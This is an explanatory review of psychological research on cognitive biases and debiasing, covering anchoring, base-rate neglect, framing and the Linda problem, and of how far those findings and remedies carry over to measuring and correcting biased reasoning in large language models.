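# Human debiasing research as a guide to correcting biased reasoning in language models

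## Cognitive biases in people and language models, and how they are measured

A cognitive bias is a tendency for judgments to depart from a correct or consistent answer in a predictable direction. Debiasing is any intervention meant to reduce such a bias. Psychologists have studied both since the 1970s, mostly in students but also in physicians and other professionals. Since about 2022, researchers have run many of the same experiments and tried many of the same remedies on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. How far the human results can guide that work matters because people now consult these models on medical, legal and financial decisions.

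The word "systematic" in the definition distinguishes bias from noise. If a bathroom scale reads a little high one day and a little low the next, its errors are noise, and averaging a week of readings mostly removes them. Averaging does not help if the scale always reads two kilos heavy, because this bias is the same in every reading.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, traced many biases to heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard calculation with an easy one. They compared these heuristics to the way people judge an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks, which works on most days but makes them overestimate distances in haze. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the error. The rule is also useful, so taking it away would make some judgments worse.

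This account challenged studies from the 1960s that had described people as competent intuitive statisticians. Fischhoff (2013), in *Debiasing*, a chapter first printed in 1982, compared the search for biases to destructive testing, in which engineers learn where they can trust a structure by loading it until it fails.

### What makes an answer wrong

To call a judgment biased, a researcher needs a standard to compare it with. Sometimes the standard is a fact, as when an estimate of the number of fjords in Norway is compared with the actual number. Often there is no such fact to look up, as with the probability that a stranger described in a paragraph works in a bank, and two sensible people who know different things may give different figures. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, note that outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine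 such figures but only constrains how they relate to one another. For example, someone who thinks A is more likely than B must think not-A is less likely than not-B. Logic constrains beliefs in a similar way, since someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument cannot consistently reject its conclusion.

The least demanding standard is that equivalent questions should get consistent answers. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) compares this to judging which of two mountains is taller, where the answer should not change when the viewer moves. But consistency does not guarantee good judgment. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) point out that a gambler who believes tails becomes likelier with each consecutive head can hold coherent probabilities and still be wrong, because each toss is independent of the earlier ones.

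*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in language models strictly, as systematic, reproducible deviation from a correct answer that someone can compute. Its tests are slightly looser, because one of the four families consists of opinion questions, which can only be checked for whether the order of the options changes the choice.

### Six biases

Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate toward it. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

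Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. In another experiment from the 1974 paper, subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group believed the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other believed the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds in the pool multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits engineers than lawyers. That factor is the same for both groups, so the first group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's. The two groups gave nearly identical answers. For one sketch that contained no useful information, both put the chance that it described an engineer at 50 percent.

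The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The standard example is the Linda problem, from the 1983 paper. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear protests. When 142 undergraduates were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and an active feminist, 85 percent chose the second option. That option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

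Those students may have taken "bank teller", set beside the longer option, to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. To make that reading less likely, Tversky and Kahneman had students rate the probability of both statements on a nine-point scale, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the plain option was reworded to mean a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist, the share fell to 57 percent. It was 56 percent when students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, and 36 percent among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and used the rating scale. Wording and training made the error less common, but many students still made it.

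A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups to choose between programs to fight a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. In the first group, 72 percent chose the certain option. The second group read a description of the same option that said 400 people would die, and only 22 percent chose it. These preferences are inconsistent with each other, though neither is wrong by itself.

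Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Researchers detect it by comparing people who know the outcome with people who do not. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that favors an existing belief and to credit such evidence too readily.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behavior depends on billions of internal numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a computer processes an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the word that actually came next. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples or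 rewards. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. A user supplies a prompt, which is the text for one task. Software then draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draws are random, one prompt can produce different answers, and researchers usually sample several. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and reasoning models get extra training to do this at length. A new conversation starts from the same weights with no memory of the last one, unless the product adds a memory. Most debiasing methods for models change either the prompt, which affects a single task, or the weights, which affects every later task.

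### The paired test and the anchoring index

A single answer rarely reveals a bias. Someone who estimates that African countries make up 45 percent of the United Nations may have been swayed by an anchor or may not know the figure. A paired test separates these possibilities by presenting the same item with and without the biasing feature, or in two opposed versions, and comparing the answers. In human studies, the two versions often go to different groups because people remember the version they have already seen. The same model weights can be tested on both versions in separate conversations, which allows a cleaner comparison than is easily achieved with people. *CogBias* uses paired tests throughout.

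Comparing answers with and without a biasing feature can yield a signed score. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave seven models paired management scenarios and sampled ten answers to each version. The score is the average answer with the biasing feature minus the average answer without it, divided by the length of the answer scale. It is positive when the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. On a scale from 1 to 11, a shift from 5 to 6 in the human direction scores +0.1.

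For anchoring, the usual measure is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the question is how many public libraries a country has. Half the conversations begin with the question of whether the number is higher or lower than 1,500, and the other half use 500 instead. If the median estimates are 1,100 and 800, they differ by 300 while the anchors differ by 1,000, so the index is 0.3. This means the estimate rises by 30 for every 100 libraries added to the anchor. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, 1 means that estimates moved as far as the anchors did, and a negative value means that they moved in the opposite direction. The index for the United Nations experiment is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

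Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out the method with an additional calibration group that estimates without an anchor. They placed their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that they were about equally extreme for every question. The unanchored answers also show how far each anchor moved the estimates. If the calibration group in the library example had said 850, the high anchor would have moved the estimate by 250 and the low one by only 50.

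In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put 60 questions of this kind to eleven models, in most cases 100 times with each anchor. The overall index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to 0.62 for a very small model in Meta's Llama series, compared with the human figure they cite of about 0.4 to 0.6. By this measure the models seem about as prone to anchoring as people, or somewhat less, but the index uses absolute values, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor counts the same as one that moved toward it.

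Measured anchoring also depends heavily on the experimental set-up. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) crossed nine models with different standing instructions, anchor distances, ways of introducing the anchor, questions and rules for outliers. The 2,430 combinations produced anchoring indexes from below zero to above 1.0, compared with a typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6. Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real. The spread is still a good reason to distrust any figure, including a low one, that rests on a single prompt.

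Moving toward an anchor is not always a mistake. If the country in the library example has 1,100 libraries, the high anchor improved the estimate, and a judge who is unsure should be moved by a number from a trustworthy source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) separates mistaken from justified movement by presenting the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source. Sound judgment would produce an index near zero for the random numbers and a higher one for the reference figures. The study also takes logarithms of the estimates and anchors so that the index compares proportional changes, which suits questions whose answers range from dozens to millions. The library example scores 0.29 on this version.

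A difficulty peculiar to models is that a correct answer may be recalled from the training text. The Linda problem and the United Nations question appear in textbooks and all over the web, so they are very likely in that text. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reuses the United Nations question with its original anchors, but as a positive control, a test where the effect should appear if the method works at all. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* replaces Linda with newly written character sketches.

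### Why human findings might carry over, and why they might not

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists two ways that language models can pick up human biases. Models learn to continue human text, which contains human errors, and the raters whose preferences guide fine-tuning have biases as well. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) examines eight biases in 45 models, using more than 2.8 million responses. Kraishan summarizes its result as answers in line with the bias in 18 to 57 percent of cases.

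Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) go further in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, arguing that models reproduce the range of human biases, often in exaggerated form, and that many of these biases grow with each generation of models. Their article is a commentary on other people's experiments, and most of its evidence concerns race, gender, dialect and similar characteristics, with much less on errors such as anchoring. Some of the biases it lists, such as a preference for writing by language models over writing by people, have no obvious source in human text, which is a difficulty for the argument that models inherit their biases from that text.

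Remedies that work on people may not work on language models, because a remedy has to act on whatever produces the error, and two reasoners can make the same error for different reasons. In the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman reversed the order of the two statements for half of their students, and it made no difference; the students were responding to how well each statement fitted Linda's description. The three models in *CogBias* picked the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. A model with this bias toward the first option will tend to commit the conjunction fallacy when the feminist bank teller is listed first and to avoid it when she is listed second. Lessons in probability would do little to correct this, but shuffling the options would at least expose it.

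Anchoring raises the same doubt. In the 1974 account, people start from the anchor and adjust too little. A model that replies with only a number shows no written adjustment, and experiments are needed to test whether anything similar happens inside it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work which found that a confident model can resist an anchor even when it is wrong, while an unsure model is swayed even when it is accurate. Unsure people are also easier to anchor, so models resemble people in this respect.

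People and language models can make the same reasoning error even if both are able to reason correctly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether models have minds, notes that psychologists do not take the conjunction fallacy to show that people cannot reason about conjunctions, since people use a different rule in certain contexts. The paper argues for the same caution about models. If that is right, some debiasing may only need to prompt the use of an existing ability.

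Some biases in models run in the opposite direction from those in people. Kraishan tested seven models for six biases, with just five test items per bias. Anchoring was the only one that ran in the human direction. Framing was reliably reversed, and three others leaned toward reversal. A correction from human research that pushes against the human error would make a reversed bias worse.

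## Fischhoff's classification of debiasing methods and its fit to language models

In the 1982 chapter "Debiasing", Fischhoff sorted the known remedies for bias by what each assumes went wrong. For example, rewriting a confusing question assumes that the question was at fault, while sending people on a statistics course assumes a fault in the people answering. The chapter came out of a project that the US Office of Naval Research paid Perceptronics, a private contractor, to run. Perceptronics' final report, *The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), prints the whole scheme.

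### Task, judge or mismatch

A faulty task may be unfair, keeping people from showing what they can do. Researchers can remedy this by raising the stakes, clarifying the instructions, discouraging second-guessing, offering a better way of responding or asking fewer questions. People may also have misunderstood the task. The researcher then tries to show that participants were pursuing another goal, took a word in another sense, faced an impossible task or missed a distinction. For example, students may have read "bank teller" in the Linda problem as "bank teller who is not a feminist." Showing such a misunderstanding removes the charge of bias but doesn't change the judgment.

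If the fault lies in the judge, the remedy depends on whether the judge can improve. For "perfectible" judges there are four steps, each more demanding than the last:

1. Warn them that the bias exists.
2. Describe it, including the direction in which it pushes answers.
3. Give them personal feedback on their own answers.
4. Train them extensively, with feedback and coaching.

For "incorrigible" judges, the remedies are to replace them, recalibrate their responses or plan on error, none of which changes how the judges think. Recalibrating means correcting answers by a known rule. Perceptronics gives the example of people who are right only 80 percent of the time when they say they are completely certain, so anyone relying on them could read "100 percent" as 80. Engineers plan on error when they add a safety margin.

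The remaining possibility is a mismatch between judge and task. The task is fair and the judge is able, but the usual way of presenting the task does not bring out that ability. Some remedies restructure the task by having people spell out what they know, look for evidence against their answer, break the problem into parts, imagine other situations or see the problem formulated differently. Fischhoff also included education in this category, by which he meant relying on subject experts or teaching people from childhood.

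Fischhoff then sorted the published studies of hindsight bias and overconfidence in this way. Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy warrants, as when people average 80 percent confidence but get 65 percent right. Remedies aimed at the task failed. Higher stakes and clearer instructions made no difference to overconfidence, and neither did warnings. Intensive training with prompt personal feedback did reduce it, as did making people list reasons why their favored answer might be wrong. Listing reasons also reduced hindsight bias, though there were fewer studies of that bias.

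In *Decision Making*, a later chapter written for space station planners, Fischhoff repeated that harder work, higher stakes and clearer instructions generally do not remove such biases, and added better-educated subjects to the list. In *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?*, Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009) judged that the findings had withstood 25 years of scrutiny. They reported that warnings, descriptions of the bias and some feedback achieved very little, and that even intensive personal feedback brought only moderate improvement. The computer games that Sellier et al. (2019) tested combine all four steps.

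One experiment from the navy project shows how correcting answers differs from improving judgment. Eight researchers who studied overconfidence, 12 untrained people, and 15 people who had taken training in probability assessment a year before answered 500 general-knowledge questions and gave their confidence in each answer. The untrained people were overconfident. The researchers, who knew about the bias, overcorrected and were slightly underconfident on average. But their confidence still varied far too little between questions they knew well and questions they barely knew. Perceptronics called this a technical correction, meaning that people changed the numbers they gave without changing their thinking in the way greater sensitivity would require.

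### Person or environment, and the cause of the error

Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, reduced Fischhoff's scheme to a practical choice between modifying the person and modifying the environment. Modifying the person covers education, thinking strategies such as looking for reasons against one's view, and formulas that replace intuition. Modifying the environment covers incentives, default options, clearer displays and workplace routines such as checklists.

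A change in the environment can improve decisions with or without improving people's reasoning. For example, many people save too little for retirement because they underestimate compound growth. An employer can show them graphs of how their savings would grow, which helps them reason about it. The employer can also ask them to commit part of their future raises to savings, which leads them to save more even if they understand compound growth no better. Soll and colleagues favor changing the environment when people are tired, distracted, hungry or upset, because they are then unlikely to apply what they have learned. This argument applies only weakly to language models, which begin every conversation with the same weights.

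In 1991, the psychologist Hal Arkes proposed classifying errors by their cause and basing the remedy on that cause. He named three causes: strategy, association and psychophysics.

A strategy-based error comes from using an inferior method, such as taking the first acceptable option without comparing the rest. The remedy is to make people care more about the result, for instance by asking them to justify their choice. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* cites psychologist Richard Larrick's point that this can work only if people already know the better method, which they often do not in everyday decisions.

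An association-based error arises when the information people meet first steers what they think of next. People who have just imagined an outcome judge it more likely than people who have not. Thinking harder does not help much if people keep drawing on the same one-sided set of memories. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* summarizes Arkes's remedy as instruction. An instruction to give reasons why the first answer could be wrong suits these errors well, because it brings up information that the first cue left out.

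Psychophysically based errors occur because the mind's response is not proportional to the stimulus. Saving $10 on a $20 purchase feels like more than saving $10 on a $1,000 one. The disease problem in the previous section works similarly, because "200 saved" and "400 will die" are measured from different reference points. *An indirect debiasing method* lists the remedies that have worked on such errors: adding new gains or losses, changing the reference point, and redescribing losses as gains.

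### Where the model interventions belong

Most interventions that researchers use on language models have a recognizable human counterpart. The main exception is steering, which changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers find a pattern in the activations that accompanies some behavior, then add or subtract that pattern while the model is running, without changing the weights or the prompt.

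| Intervention on a model | Closest human remedy | Fischhoff's heading | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified instructions | Clarify instructions | Unfair task | Good |
| Warning prompts, which name or describe the bias | Warn of the problem and describe it | Perfectible judge | Partial: the effect ends with the conversation |
| Self-critique, in which the model looks for faults in its answer | Search for discrepant information | Mismatch | Good |
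| Rewritten inputs, with the biasing material taken out | Offer alternative formulations | Mismatch | Partial: the model itself may do the rewriting |
| Reformatted numbers, such as counts in place of percentages | Offer alternative formulations | Mismatch | Good |
| Averaging several answers | None listed; planning on error is nearest | Incorrigible judge | Poor |
| Recalibrated outputs | Recalibrate responses | Incorrigible judge | Good |
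| Fine-tuning | Train extensively | Perfectible judge | Poor |
| Steering internal activations | None | None | None |

Some developers of these methods deliberately borrowed from the human literature. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested two methods from research on paid online workers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, measuring six biases before and after. They had found that existing remedies for models either work only for certain biases or need long inputs or outputs. *Could you be wrong* (2025), which cites Arkes, Larrick and Soll, uses the question in its title as a self-critique prompt.

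Fischhoff's scheme fits language models worst where it depends on separating the task from the judge. A person's habits of thought are separate from the wording of a question, but a clearer question, a warning and a request for self-critique all reach a model as text in the same prompt. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of research on people, suggests a more useful distinction, between interventions that change a person's ability or motivation, which the person then carries into new situations, and those that change how the person handles the judgment at hand. Every prompt is of the second kind, including one written to teach a general lesson.

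For language models, Fischhoff's four steps therefore fall into two kinds. A developer can put a warning, a description of the bias and feedback on earlier answers into a prompt, but extensive training changes the weights. Raising the stakes can take either form. A promise of payment only adds text to the prompt, whereas a reward during fine-tuning changes the weights.

*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) also falls between categories. Its method adapts advice from psychology about recognizing, analyzing and addressing one's biases. It determines whether a prompt contains a bias, identifies which kind, and tries to remove it, repeating these steps as needed. This changes the task, but it depends on the judge's skill at spotting the bias, since a model that misses it will leave the prompt unchanged.

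Fine-tuning resembles Fischhoff's extensive training, but courses for people usually teach principles they can state, such as the rule that small samples are unreliable. Fine-tuning does not require a stated principle, though developers can include written explanations in the examples. Good answers on trained problems do not show whether the model can describe what it learned. Fine-tuning also resembles replacing the judge, because it produces a new set of weights. The developer can keep the old weights and run both versions on the same questions, which is impossible with a person who has taken a course.

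A bias that persists under every prompt is "incorrigible" only while the model's weights are fixed. A hospital that rents access to a model may only be able to correct its outputs or switch to another model, but the model's developer can retrain it. Fischhoff's distinction therefore depends partly on who controls the weights when it is applied to models, whereas for people it was about what the judge could learn.

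Recalibration works almost the same way for language models and has the same limits. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence in two answers, one right and one wrong. A rule that turns every 90 into 70 may make the model's confidence correct on average, but both answers will now be rated 70 percent, so the user still cannot tell which to trust. The eight overconfidence researchers had the same problem, since their average confidence had improved more than their ability to tell what they knew from what they didn't.

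Averaging, which reduces noise but not bias, has no entry of its own in Fischhoff's list. Steering fits none of his categories, because it changes the model's processing directly, without teaching, persuasion or a new task. It would count as modifying the person under Soll and colleagues' division, though no method for people works quite this way.

### Whether the location of the fault predicts the remedy

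Fischhoff's own review gives the scheme some support. If confusing instructions or low stakes caused overconfidence, fixing them should have reduced it, and it did not. Such failures rule out one possible source of the error. Successes are weaker evidence, because training the judge and restructuring the task both reduced overconfidence, so the success of one remedy does not show that the fault lay only in the part it addressed. The category also does not determine which remedy will work, since warnings and extensive training both assume a perfectible judge and only training worked.

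Arkes's account implies, more specifically, that incentives should help mainly when a bias comes from lack of effort. Soll and colleagues find roughly this pattern, with incentives having a much weaker effect on other biases and sometimes doing harm. In one experiment, people paid for accuracy were more likely to try to improve on a reliable formula with their own hunches, and they did worse than people who were not paid.

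*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* compared the effects of several methods on a measure of reflective thinking. Monetary incentives raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, having to justify decisions by 0.19, a short debiasing course by 0.31, and a long one by 0.58. The ranking is uncertain because an earlier study, which used a different control group, found an effect of 0.47 for justification.

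A broader review, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024), provides evidence against all the schemes. It covered 100 experiments on more than 40 errors and biases, and grouped the biases by underlying mental process and the remedies by whether they targeted the decision-maker's mind or surroundings. Both kinds of remedy reduced biases in every group. If the location of the fault dictated the remedy, at least some groups should have responded to only one kind. This evidence is weak, though, because none of the experiments compared the two kinds directly, so one may still work much better than the other for a given bias.

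The schemes also classify the same remedy differently. Fischhoff treats asking people for reasons against their own view as a cure for mismatch, Soll and colleagues treat it as a modification of the person, and Fasolo and colleagues treat it as a form of training. People respond to the request in the same way however it is classified, so its category can hardly predict their response.

A specific hypothesis about how an error arises is more useful than the general diagnosis that the fault is in the judge, even when that diagnosis is true, as in these two examples. Milkman and colleagues describe how Paul Slovic and Fischhoff suspected that hindsight bias comes from a failure to use knowledge people already have. They predicted that evidence contrary to the actual outcome would reduce the bias, and it did. Other researchers suspected that people claim too much credit for group work because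 they think only about their own part. Asking them to also estimate everyone else's contribution reduced the overclaiming.

*CogBias*, a study of language models by Huang and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It found that debiasing instructions made three models more accurate on framing items but much less accurate on items about choosing between money now and money later. Fischhoff's scheme gives no reason to expect one remedy to have opposite effects. Under Arkes's scheme, the remedy for the framing items would have been to redescribe them, yet instructions helped. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have disrupted rules of thumb that were helping the models on the money items, but this is a guess that further experiments could check.

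Direct comparisons of remedies, like paired tests, are easier with models than with people. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) compared remedies for social biases such as stereotyping. It turned interventions from psychology into step-by-step procedures and tested them on three models against eleven existing methods. The two that ranked highest both relied on revision. One trained it into the model, and the other had the model revise its own answers. If errors such as anchoring behave similarly, the choice of procedure may matter more than whether developers train it into the model or put it in the prompt.

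## Intelligence, model size and reasoning time

Psychologists have found that whether more intelligent people are less biased depends on the bias and on how the experimenter tests for it. The same is true of language models, so developers cannot assume that more capable models will make debiasing unnecessary.

### Cognitive ability and bias in people

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many classic biases do not correlate with cognitive ability. These include anchoring, framing effects, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and the sunk-cost effect, which is the tendency to stick with a failing plan because one has already invested in it.

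In another experiment, people with higher cognitive ability did avoid some other errors. One was denominator neglect, such as preferring a lottery with 9 winning tickets in 100 to a lottery with 1 in 10 because 9 is more than 1. Another was probability matching. Suppose a light flashes red 70 percent of the time and green otherwise, in random order. Someone who always guesses red will be right 70 percent of the time, but many people guess red on 70 percent of the flashes and green on the rest, so they are right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

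Myside bias, which is related to confirmation bias, means judging evidence and arguments by whether they favor one's own side. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, a summary by Stanovich's group, describes it as virtually independent of intelligence. The group compared students of higher and lower ability on 15 political issues, and the abler students showed no less myside bias on any issue. Higher ability also doesn't reduce the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others.

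Intelligence and rationality are still related overall. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that people who score higher on tests of rational thinking also tend to be better at solving novel problems. Stanovich and West worked mostly with university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

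The same pair had earlier found that ability mattered a good deal for two of the biases on the 2008 list. They gave the Linda problem to 150 students. The 121 who committed the conjunction fallacy scored an average of 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college admission test, than the 29 who avoided it. They also gave students both versions of the disease problem. Most students made the same choice both times, and they had higher ability on average than those whose choice changed with the wording.

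How much ability matters depends on the experiment's design. It makes little difference in between-subjects tests, in which each person sees only one version of the problem. A student who reads that 200 people will be saved, but not that 400 will die, has no hint that the wording matters. A student who reads both versions may notice that they are equivalent, and an able student is more likely to do so. Ability therefore seems to help people resolve a conflict between intuition and rule once they can see it, but helps them much less to detect one that the experiment hides.

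In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich explains these errors as failures to meet one of three requirements for a rational answer. A person must know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and override the first answer that came to mind. In the Linda problem, this means knowing that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone, recognizing that a question about a woman's character is also about probability, and rejecting the description that fits her better. Ability helps most with overriding, because a person has to hold back a tempting answer while working out another. It helps little when someone never learned the rule or sees no reason to use it.

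One of Stanovich and West's earlier results fits this account poorly. Students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive AIDS test has the disease, given that one person in 1,000 has it and that the test wrongly flags 5 percent of people without it. By Bayes' rule, the answer is just under 2 percent. The students who answered above 90 percent had higher cognitive ability than those who answered below 10 percent. If hardly anyone knew the rule, ability should have made no difference, but higher ability was associated with the wrong answer. Stanovich and West took this as a sign that the accepted answer might be open to dispute. Their argument has some force, but the ability of the people who give an answer is a poor way to settle a question of arithmetic.

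*Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) offers a rival explanation for why ability sometimes helps. It proposes that able people differ in their first, intuitive answers, and so may have less to override. If so, telling a less able person to think longer will not reproduce what an able person does.

### Slowing people down

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, tested the effect of extra thinking on 1,706 online participants. They first checked who knew the relevant rules by asking easy questions without a tempting wrong answer. In one, participants ranked the chances that a woman's car is green, that it has Bluetooth speakers, and that it is green and has Bluetooth speakers. At least a day later, participants answered 12 harder problems covering six biases, including the Linda problem. The researchers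 told some participants to reflect deeply on each problem and others to give the first answer that came to mind, while a control group worked at its own pace.

The control group solved 7.07 of the 12 problems on average, the reflective group 7.39 and the hurried group 6.26. About 70 percent of the gap between the reflective and hurried groups came from rushing. The reflective group took about a quarter longer than the control group, but its improvement was too small to establish firmly.

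Instructions to reflect raised the average share of the 12 problems solved only from 59 to 62 percent. Differences between people were much larger. The participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have an attractive wrong answer. The best known asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants who got all three questions wrong solved 42 percent of the problems, and those who got all three right solved 70 percent. Access to the right rule predicted success even after accounting for these differences. The results suggest that reflection works best in people who have the rule, since those who lack it may just apply a faulty rule of thumb more carefully.

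Paying people for good answers also makes them think longer, with equally modest results. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered some of their 1,236 college students in Nairobi very large rewards for good answers on tasks that included anchoring and base-rate neglect. These students took 40 percent longer but did only slightly better or no better. Reflection is especially unlikely to correct anchoring. Lawson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reflective people were no less anchored than others, and no simple rule turns an anchored estimate into an unanchored one.

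### Larger models

Early work, on models now of only historical interest, suggested that biased reasoning would disappear as models improved. GPT-3 made several human-like errors on classic problems, and Kraishan describes a study in which the intuitive biases of early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

*The Bias is in the Details* is a much broader test. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios for eight biases, and software filled in names and numbers to make 25 variants of each scenario. Every variant came in five levels of detail, giving 27,500 prompts per model. The researchers counted how often each of 45 models gave the biased answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate, at 17.8 percent, and GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, practically tied with it. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series had the highest, at 57.3 percent.

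The models in that series differ mainly in size (the number of weights). The table gives the percentage of biased answers for four of them. Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and representativeness means judging it by resemblance to a stereotype.

| Bias | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 60 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
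| Availability | 36 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Anchoring | 44 | 42 | 28 | 24 |
| Framing | 70 | 64 | 40 | 44 |
| Representativeness | 57 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| Average of all eight biases | 57 | 39 | 31 | 31 |

Larger models are less biased on average, but the gain levels off at around 32 billion parameters. Confirmation bias is almost gone at 7 billion, while anchoring only begins to fall above that size and representativeness bias does not fall at all. Newer models did better in at least one series, Google's Gemini Flash, which gave 40 percent biased answers in version 1.5 and 27 percent in version 2.0. This is a small counterexample to the claim by Marin-Llobet and colleagues that many biases grow with each generation of models.

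These percentages reflect guessing and knowledge as well as bias, because the researchers did not use paired tests. A tiny model that picks options at random will often pick the biased one. A model can also seem to resist bias because it already knows the answer. The study's example of anchoring is a person who reads that 130,000 people traveled on Florida's interstates and must then estimate the state's population. A model that has learned that Florida has over 20 million people will answer well, even if it is as easy to anchor as any other model on questions it can't answer from memory.

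The flat line for representativeness may instead reflect how answers are scored. In one item, the model has to say whether casually dressed Benjamin or formally dressed James is more likely to be a photographer, and only "it could be either" counts as unbiased. But clothes are some evidence about a person's job, so a capable model that picks Benjamin is not obviously making a mistake.

Better-controlled evidence also suggests that more capable models anchor less. In the study by Huang, Bie and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was the least anchored and a very small Llama model was the most. But the two models differ in size, training and reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made the difference.

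### Longer reasoning

*The Bias is in the Details* allows a closer comparison because it tested two Qwen models with 32 billion weights, the ordinary Qwen2.5 and one with further training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The model with the extra training gave biased answers to 14 percent of the framing prompts, compared with 40 percent for the ordinary model. On anchoring, the two were almost equally biased, at 27 and 28 percent.

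Kraishan's October 2026 study varied the amount of reasoning directly. Its 30 paired scenarios covered anchoring, framing, availability, confirmation bias, loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing course of action). Kraishan compared each reasoning model from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families with one from the same family that answers without reasoning first. For GPT-5.1, the comparison was the same model with reasoning switched off.

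Kraishan also set reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), but these were a poor guide to how many tokens the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the limits but never averaged more than 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged more than 1,000 even when the limit was zero. Kraishan therefore based the analysis on the number of tokens each model actually used.

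In all four families, the reasoning model was slightly more biased than its sibling, by an average of 0.031 of the length of the answer scale (95 percent confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The difference could therefore be due to chance, but any benefit from reasoning is probably small. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens. Claude provides the cleanest evidence because its weights stayed the same while its reasoning grew from nothing to several hundred tokens. The size of its bias did not change.

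Anchoring, the only bias that ran in the human direction, shifted answers by 0.11 to 0.20 of the scale, depending on the model. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the shift on all five anchoring items, but the average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The framing effect ran opposite to the human direction and averaged 0.34. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were also reversed in every model, but less reliably.

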